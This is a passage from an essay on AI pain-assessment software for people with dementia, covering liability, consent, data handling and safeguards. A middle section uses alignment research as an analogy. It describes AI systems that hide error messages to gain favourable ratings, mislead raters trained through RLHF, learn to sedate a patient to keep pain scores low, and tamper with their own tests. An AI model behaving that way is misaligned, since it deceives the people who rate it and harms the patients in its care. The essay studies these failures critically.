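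In *Bergman v. Chin*, a 2001 California case, nurses repeatedly recorded pain scores of 7 to 10 for an 85-year-old man dying of cancer. A jury found that his doctor's failure to treat the pain properly was elder abuse and awarded the family $1.5 million, which the judge cut to $250,000. The family sued under the elder abuse law because California did not then allow ordinary malpractice damages for the pain of a patient who had died. Such limits matter in nursing homes, where a resident may die before a case reaches court. Unlike Victor, this patient could give the scores himself.

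Software may change how jurors judge a clinician who missed a problem. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient when AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the effect. A radiologist's lawyer can also have another expert re-read the scan, but nobody can re-examine how much pain a nonverbal patient was in at an earlier time.

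### A low score while the patient suffered

Now suppose Victor moans all night with the same broken hip. The carer ticks five items, including one for a painful medical condition. With a single facial sign, the total is only 6, which counts as "no pain", so a nurse gives him a sedative that a doctor prescribed for agitation.

The FDA's adjunctive-use condition weakens the nurse's legal position. The label must include an instruction to interpret the score in the context of all available clinical information, and the man's moaning and painful condition were good reasons to look further. The doctor may be liable if he prescribed the sedative without asking about other causes of agitation. The home would be in a worse legal position if its policy allowed staff to stop looking for pain after a low score, or if it used the app on residents outside the approved group.

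A claim against the manufacturer would probably concern the app's design or warnings. If Victor's stroke had weakened his face and the label did not say that the study excluded patients with facial weakness, his lawyer could argue that the company failed to warn staff. If the label did say so, much of the responsibility would shift to the people who used the app on him anyway. The required disclosures therefore protect patients only if staff read them and have another way to assess patients the study excluded.

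A new European product liability directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That presumption could help a family that cannot examine the algorithm, but they would still need to show that Victor was harmed.

The "no pain" result in the record shows that the nurse checked before sedating Victor, but the five ticks show that her colleague had seen signs of distress. The most useful evidence would be the video, but it does not exist. PainChek explains that the app analyses the face on the device and never saves the images. This protects Victor's privacy, but it also means that no expert could later determine whether the camera had missed a grimace.

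### A high score and an opioid injury

In a third case, Victor is frightened rather than in pain. He scores 17, a doctor starts him on an opioid patch the same day, and Victor becomes drowsy, falls and breaks his wrist. The doctor is the most likely defendant, because he chose the drug and should have considered the cause of the distress, safer treatments and Victor's other medicines. The nurse may be liable if she failed to watch for drowsiness. If the home required a strong painkiller for every "severe" score, it used the device to replace the judgment it was meant to assist.

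The manufacturer would argue that a clinician interpreted the score and chose the treatment that caused the injury. American courts often accept a similar argument about prescription products if the company properly warned the prescriber. The argument is weaker if a software fault produced the score of 17, especially because the FDA identified inappropriate treatment after a falsely high score as a risk of such devices.

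A score of 17 alone seems to support the doctor, but the full record may not. It could show that 15 of the points came from the checklist, several of them for events in the past week, and that nobody repeated the assessment after the patch went on. A doctor who had examined Victor, tried paracetamol first and recorded the response would be much better protected, and Victor might not have fallen.

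### How fear of liability can change care

The harm in the third case is far easier to discover than the harm in the second. Missed pain in a man who cannot speak may leave no evidence, whereas a fall after an opioid leaves a fracture, a hospital record and a prescription.

The threshold rule for alarms shows how this can distort treatment. Suppose missed pain is four times as bad for Victor as unnecessary treatment, so he would want treatment whenever his chance of pain was above 20%. Suppose also that half of the harm from unnecessary treatment is discovered, but only a tenth of the harm from missed pain. A doctor who considers only blame would then weigh unnecessary treatment at 0.5 and missed pain at 0.4, and would treat Victor only when his chance of pain was above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. If good records also revealed half of the harm from missed pain, the threshold would return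 to 20%.

The argument for time-stamped scores is strong, but staff can adapt to them in ways that help nobody. A nurse who expects questions about untreated pain may tick every doubtful item to justify a painkiller. A nurse who expects questions about unanswered alarms may avoid assessing residents at night, because without a score there is nothing to respond to. A doctor may prescribe something after every high score just to show that he acted, or refuse opioids even to residents who need them.

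Price, Gerke and Cohen argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that existing law encourages doctors to follow accepted practice and use AI mainly to confirm it. This protects patients from bad software. However, the main reason to buy pain-assessment software is to detect pain staff would have missed, and the same incentive discourages them from acting when it does.

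A home could reduce these pressures by recording what staff considered and did after each score, and by not punishing them for reasonably disregarding one. Inspectors could ask about residents with few assessments as well as those with high scores.

### Consent from someone who cannot give it

PainChek's *Data consent policy* (2018) requires the person using the app to have the consent of the person they assess. Most residents with severe dementia cannot give it. PainChek's *Privacy information for patients and residents* states instead that the facility has decided that technology like the app is in the resident's "best interests" and has identified a legal basis for using their data.

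Who may decide for a resident depends on the country. In England, staff can provide care they reasonably believe is in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity, but they should first help the person decide and, where practical, consult those close to them. An attorney or court-appointed deputy with the right powers can decide instead. American states have their own rules on health care agents and on which relatives can act if the patient has not appointed one.

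A three-second face scan during routine care seems a small intrusion, and asking a resident's daughter to approve each one would mostly delay pain relief. A general agreement when the resident moves in is more practical, as long as the daughter knows what it covers. A bedroom camera needs a separate decision because it would be on even when nobody suspected pain, and could capture washing, visits and a roommate who hasn't consented.

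Someone who cannot consent can still object. If Victor turns away or pushes the phone aside, the carer can stop and assess him without the camera. PainChek counts resisting care as a sign of pain, so a carer who interprets his objection to being filmed as resistance to care could add a point to his pain score.

### Where the data go

PainChek's descriptions of its data handling are hard to reconcile. In its privacy information for residents, the company states that personal information is not "transferred or otherwise disclosed to PainChek". On its security page, it says that names, dates of birth and assessment details leave the device and that it keeps them in its database. Both statements may be legally accurate if the company only stores the data on the facility's behalf, but a relative who read only the first would probably not realise that PainChek holds the data.

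The company does not use residents' faces to train its AI, but the 2018 policy allows other uses of their data. The user agrees that the company may use anonymised data for analytics, education and publication, and may use the patient's information, including health information, for "direct marketing in relation to the App". A carer who accepts these terms to start an assessment is agreeing to uses of the resident's data that have little to do with relieving the resident's pain.

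Hoti and colleagues analysed 2.1 million assessments from 434 care providers. The company supplied the data without names under its service agreements, and the providers have separate agreements with residents or their legal representatives about using such data. Other researchers can request the data, but they need the company's approval and may not use it for product-related work. That restriction could prevent a competitor, or a group building a free alternative, from learning from the data.

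There is a good case for reusing the data, because rare failures show up only in large datasets and finding them would benefit future residents. But this dataset had no information on the type or severity of dementia, other illnesses or medicines, so it could not show whether the app fails people with Parkinson's disease or those on sedatives. Removing names also does not make everyone anonymous, because the residents were aged 65 to 110 and a home is unlikely to have more than one resident aged 110. Families would have more reason to agree to reuse if independent researchers could use the data to check the app's accuracy as well as to study pain.

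### What patients and families think

Saunders, Crookes and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Pain Assessment*, surveyed older patients and their relatives at a large private hospital in Western Australia, where nurses on two wards used PainChek Universal. About 90% of the 96 patients called it a positive addition to their assessments, and 84% agreed that it could make the assessments more accurate.

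However, all of these patients could report their own pain. The nurses asked them for a number from 0 to 10, entered it on an iPad, and never used the facial analysis. The results show that older patients don't mind a nurse recording their answer on a tablet, but they are little guide to how people feel when software judges the pain of someone who cannot answer. One of the researchers helped invent the app, is chief scientific officer of the company and owns shares in it.

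The relatives' answers are even less certain. Of the 16 who gave an opinion, 14 thought the app could improve accuracy, but another 11 did not know or did not answer. Two relatives worried about privacy, one of them about a father's personal information being "shared over various technologies". A patient commented that "people are the important part rather than the iPads".

Of the 128 relatives who were willing to take part, 101 could not complete the survey because they did not know that the nurses were using the app. Visiting restrictions during the pandemic may explain much of this. These patients could at least have told their families about the app themselves, which a resident with severe dementia could not do. Saunders and colleagues consider it vitally important to find out what families think when staff use the facial analysis on such patients.

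## Aligning an AI system with someone who cannot correct it

Victor cannot tell researchers what he thinks of pain software, though his relatives can. This makes the software a hard case of what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what is good for the people it serves. Those people can usually help by setting the goal, judging the results and complaining when something goes wrong. Victor can do none of this. Developers decided which signs count as pain, and a carer judges whether a score looks right. If the score is too low, Victor can only keep moaning, and someone may respond by giving him a sedative.

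### Who rates the output

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The method relies on raters knowing whether an answer serves them. That assumption is often reasonable, since someone who asked for a computer program, for example, can run it.

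Someone other than the patient decides what counts as a good result from pain assessment software. If developers trained the software on approval ratings, carers would give those ratings. The apps now on sale do not appear to be trained this way, but developers have fitted them to observers' scores, and care homes tend to keep the tools their staff like.

Most carers want residents to be comfortable, but they also want a calm shift. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the true value of an action from a rater's systematic bias and from random noise. The noise averages out over many ratings, but the bias does not. If a thousand carers all rate quiet residents a little too favourably, the average of their ratings will be very precise but still too favourable.

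Raters can also make mistakes without any such interest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers by up to 9.4% on a question-answering task and 14.3% in programming, but barely made the answers more correct. People also made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work. Rewarding correct answers directly improved correctness and made the model mislead people far less often. Nobody can train a system this way to assess Victor's pain, because there are no known correct answers to reward.

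### When quiet looks like comfort

A reward is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the goal it stands in for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A proxy can track the goal at first and then fail when a system is optimized for it, because some ways of improving the score do nothing for the goal. Pain scores are especially vulnerable because a comfortable patient and a heavily sedated one can both score zero.

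In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the people rating an AI system see only part of the situation. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors tends to assume the installation worked, so training on the user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide the messages. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such training produces systems that appear to perform better than they do, that waste effort making a good impression, or both.

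The same thing could happen to a system that chose Victor's treatment and learned from a carer's ratings. Suppose comfort is worth 0, pain −10, and pain under sedation −12, because he is then also drowsy and may fall. A painkiller relieves his pain 60% of the time. A sedative quietens him 90% of the time but never relieves the pain. The carer does not know which drug he received and assumes that a quiet resident has an 80% chance of being comfortable. She therefore rates quiet at −2.4 (a 20% chance of −12) and moaning at −10.

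| | Painkiller | Sedative |
|---|---|---|
| How often Victor goes quiet | 60% | 90% |
| Carer's average rating | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| Actual average result for Victor | −4.0 | −12.0 |

The system would learn to sedate him, even though the carer rated honestly and wanted him to be comfortable. Telling her which drug he had taken would correct this error. Lang and colleagues find that accounting for what raters cannot see sometimes solves the problem, but in other realistic cases the ratings do not contain enough information to recover the true goal.

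Leaving the patient out of the goal altogether is worse. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that a learner trained only on its own reward behaves identically in two worlds that differ only in what harms the person in its care. A system rewarded only for low pain scores would therefore use sedatives just as readily if they hid pain as if they relieved it.

### Working out what someone wants from what they do

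Another approach would learn from the patient's own behaviour, without a rater. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from their actions, much as economists infer preferences from what people buy, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants. Actions depend on a person's goals and on how the person acts on them, and an observer sees only the actions. The same actions could come from someone who pursues a goal competently, someone who has no goal, or someone who consistently acts against their own interests. Watching for longer does not help. Neither does choosing the simplest explanation, because absurd explanations can be as simple as sensible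 ones.

Similarly, Victor's face could be still because he is comfortable and his expressions are normal, or because he is in severe pain and his stroke has weakened his face. Observers cannot tell which is true by watching more video of his face. They need outside knowledge, such as that broken hips hurt and that strokes can weaken facial muscles.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system also needs assumptions about values that it cannot get from observation. It is fairly safe to assume that a patient wants less pain, since nearly everyone does, but much less clear what the patient would give up for relief. One man might accept drowsiness, while another would rather ache and stay awake for his daughter's visit. Camera footage cannot show which Victor would choose, but people who knew him before his stroke may be able to say.

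### How a score can fall while the pain continues

Sedation is the best documented way to lower a pain score without necessarily relieving pain. Wojnar-Gruszka, Sega and colleagues (2022), in *Pain Assessment with the BPS and CCPOT Behavioral Pain Scales*, analysed 1,005 measurements of 81 ventilated patients in Kraków. During painful care, CPOT scores were on average 0.363 points lower for each step deeper in sedation on the Richmond scale. Deepening sedation from −1 (drowsy) to −5 (no response) would therefore lower the score by about 1.5 points, half the usual threshold for pain.

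Ikeda, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability, Validity, and Reliability of the Japanese Version*, found a stronger effect in 37 ventilated children. The children were deeply sedated in 69% of the observations, and three observers gave the lowest Behavioral Pain Scale score 76% to 84% of the time. Ikeda and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect masked pain. But scores did not clearly rise during painful procedures in the less sedated children either, so sedation may not fully explain the low scores. Deep sedation can also prevent a patient from feeling pain at all, and neither study could distinguish this from masking.

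Antipsychotics can lower care-home residents' PainChek scores in a similar way. *Could negative behaviors by patients with dementia be positive communication?* cites a review that found strong evidence for five body movements as signs of pain: physical aggression, restlessness, guarding, rubbing and rigidity. Antipsychotics may suppress aggression and restlessness.

To detect this, staff could record the patient's alertness with every pain score. Intensive care units already have the Richmond scale, and a care home could record hours awake, walking and meals eaten. A fall in the pain score would then count as possible relief only if the patient was at least as alert as before.

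A score can also fall because staff learn which answers create work. Suppose a home requires a nurse to examine every resident who scores 7 or more on PainChek. A tired carer who sees that a resident's score has reached 7 may decide that a refused breakfast does not count as an altered routine. She may not be lying, since many items are matters of judgment.

No published study appears to have looked for this in PainChek's data, but it would be detectable. If a home recorded 300 scores of 5, 420 of 6, 90 of 7 and 200 of 8, residents' pain would be unlikely to explain the cluster just below the threshold. An auditor could also compare the camera's part of the score with the carer's. If carers tick fewer boxes after the rule comes in but residents show as many facial signs as before, the rule has probably changed the scoring.

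Timing can have an even larger effect. In the Kraków study, about 4% of measurements at rest showed signs of pain, compared with about a third of those during suctioning, turning or dressing changes. A unit that made half its assessments during these procedures would record pain in about 18% of all its assessments. If it made only a tenth of its assessments during these procedures, that figure would fall to about 7%, although no patient would be any more comfortable.

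Managers can shift a model's scores without asking anyone to give a false one. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) trained a model on a selection of real ratings by 48 people of how hazardous road videos looked. They used people's past ratings to choose who rated which video, and kept everyone's workload the same. These choices alone raised the model's average hazard rating by 3.6 points out of 100, or lowered it by 3.5, although every rating was honest. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored people's ratings, narrowed the gap between the two results.

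A care home could similarly choose assessment times and assessors at random, and report scores at rest separately from scores during movement. Surprise assessments during washing would show whether routine assessments are held at less painful times of day.

### Whether pain software wrongs the patient

Some philosophers object to automated pain assessment even when it is reasonably accurate. They draw on Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. *Inaudible and invisible* applies Fricker's two main types to pain. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe a person less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of an experience. People in pain are vulnerable to both because they are certain of their pain, but nobody else can observe it directly.

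*AI and the Complexity of Pain* (Naeem, 2025) argues that software built on a few indicators and narrow datasets could worsen such injustices, particularly for marginalised groups. *Automatic Pain Detection* (Romele, 2022) objects that these technologies are meant to provide knowledge of pain that is more "certain" and "objective" than anything sufferers' own accounts could offer. *Automated Pain Recognition for Non-clinical Applications* (Loh, Romele and colleagues, 2025) discusses objectivity and epistemic injustice in uses outside medicine. *Capturing Pain with Algorithms* (Lange) points to the paradox that developers often train systems on patients' self-reports in order to do without such reports.

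Critics typically describe a patient with a bad back whose test finds nothing and whose doctor believes the test. Some bioethicists want medical and engineering schools to teach the habit of epistemic humility, which means questioning one's own claims to knowledge and taking seriously what others may know better. That would help a doctor who trusts a machine too much, but would do little for a carer who knows the score may be wrong and has no time to check.

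Hummel (2026) replies in *Privilege Under Review* that a charge of epistemic injustice needs evidence. Clinicians who defer to software may be mistaken without being prejudiced, and not every discounted opinion deserved more weight. He accepts that injustice occurs when an inaccurate tool displaces people who know better, citing NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. He thinks much depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the judgment it replaces, and on whether care improves. He adds that accurate AI could help people whom the health system has silenced, though needing a machine to be heard may itself be a symptom of injustice.

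The case for the software is strongest for patients like Victor, who has given no spoken report that it could override and who may get no assessment without it. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* (Kunz, Seuss and colleagues, 2017) notes that an ideal observer would be well trained and watch the patient continuously, which no real service can provide. In *Symposia Abstracts*, Thomas Hadjistavropoulos, a psychologist in the Regina group developing bedroom cameras, also cites the shortage of staff. Even bioethicists who worry about epistemic injustice accept that the software may benefit patients who cannot communicate.

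Victor can no longer say where it hurts or how much, but he is still the only one who knows. Moaning or pushing a hand away may be the closest he can come to testimony. Software can also displace the testimony of people who know him. If a carer who has looked after him for six years insists that something is wrong and a nurse dismisses her because the app gave a 5, Victor loses his best advocate. His pain then goes untreated whatever the nurse's reasons, though whether this counts as injustice in Fricker's sense depends on them.

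The objection is therefore strongest when a patient can still answer or someone close to him has noticed something. Otherwise, the software's accuracy matters more than the fact that a machine produced the score.

### What each safeguard can do

**Asking the patient first** is the only safeguard that lets the patient correct the score, so it should come before the others. Staff can try a yes/no question, a picture board or an eye-operated screen, and try again later if the patient is drowsy or confused. An app that works without the patient's answer makes this step easy to skip, so a care home could require staff to record the attempt before they start the app. If the patient's answer and the score conflict, the answer should normally prevail. The home should also record the conflict, because direct evidence of the app's errors is rare.

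A personal baseline that corrects for a patient's drooping mouth can also hide lasting pain, especially if the software keeps updating it. Suppose Victor's usual score is 3, and an unnoticed fracture raises it to 9 and keeps it there. A system that compares him with the previous four weeks would show a rise of 6 on the first day and no rise a month later. When staff replace a baseline, they should save the old one and record why they replaced it.

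When staff give a painkiller to test whether a patient is in pain, one lower pain score afterwards is weak evidence, because scores also fell on placebo in the Norwegian depression trial. Staff can strengthen the test by deciding beforehand what should improve and when, and by leaving the scoring to someone who does not know when treatment began. They can also stop the drug to see whether the signs return. If the painkiller does not help, the patient may still be in pain, since paracetamol may do little for nerve pain like Victor's.

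Interviews with recovered intensive care patients can reveal suffering that no observer saw. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* describes patients who remember being awake while a muscle-blocking drug prevented them from moving. It cites evidence that 20–45% of emergency patients who are given a breathing tube receive no pain relief or sedation afterward.

Memory is an unreliable record, though. *Patient Perspectives on Repeat Intubation Following Mechanical Ventilation* surveyed 27 people who had been on a ventilator. Eight called intubation painful and 19 said it was not, but 12 remembered nothing of their time with the tube. At least four of the "not painful" answers must have come from people with no memory of it. Interviews also miss everyone who died, and newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot be interviewed.

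An independent advocate, such as a relative or an appointed outsider, can complain on Victor's behalf. The advocate could review his past scores and medicines, ask why he sleeps all afternoon and demand a new assessment. Advocates have no special way of knowing how much pain he is in, and relatives may have interests of their own, such as wanting him awake for visits or calm enough to keep his place in the home. Advocates are useful mainly because they are not paid to keep the ward quiet, but they can help only if staff have to respond to them.

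Publishing the alarm threshold lets families challenge the care home's choice, but it also shows staff which total score to stay below. Publication therefore works best alongside checks for scores that cluster just below the threshold.

Outside auditors should gain nothing from a low pain score, which rules out the vendor and the care home, and perhaps a funder that pays for pain treatment. They could reassess a random sample of residents soon after a "no pain" result. If one in ten such results misses visible pain, 20 reassessments have an 88% chance of finding at least one missed case.

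Auditors are observers too, and will miss pain that does not show. They could partly avoid this by starting from injuries that staff found late, such as fractures or dental abscesses, and checking the pain scores from the days before each was found. A run of "no pain" results in residents who had broken hips would be serious evidence against the tool or the way staff use it, and would not depend on anyone's judgment of a resident's face. These audits would be inexpensive where homes already keep dated scores.

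### How far the comparison with other AI goes

The comparison with other AI systems holds best for the basic problem that a chatbot's raters and Victor's carer both judge by what they can see. A patient can have a low pain score without being comfortable, just as a chatbot's answer can win approval without being correct.

The comparison is weaker on where the pressure to game the score comes from. In the cases Wang and colleagues survey, AI models find the shortcuts themselves, and some tamper with the tests used to judge them. A pain app with a fixed model does not search for ways to lower its scores. The pressure comes from tired carers, managers and inspections, so staffing and audits will probably do more good than better training methods. That would change if a hospital connected the score to a drug pump that learned to keep it low, because the pump could learn on its own to sedate the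 patient, as in the worked example.

Alignment researchers also worry that future systems will do work too complex for people to judge. Pain assessment is instead difficult because nobody else has access to the patient's experience, and a more capable carer or a larger model would not change that. But relieving pain is a much narrower goal than serving human values in general, and human bodies are alike enough that staff can reasonably assume a broken hip hurts.

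An error in how software reads pain in people with advanced dementia can continue for years without anyone finding out, because these patients do not recover and cannot report it later. By contrast, some ventilated patients recover and can tell staff what they missed, and a programmer misled by a chatbot may discover the mistake when the program fails.
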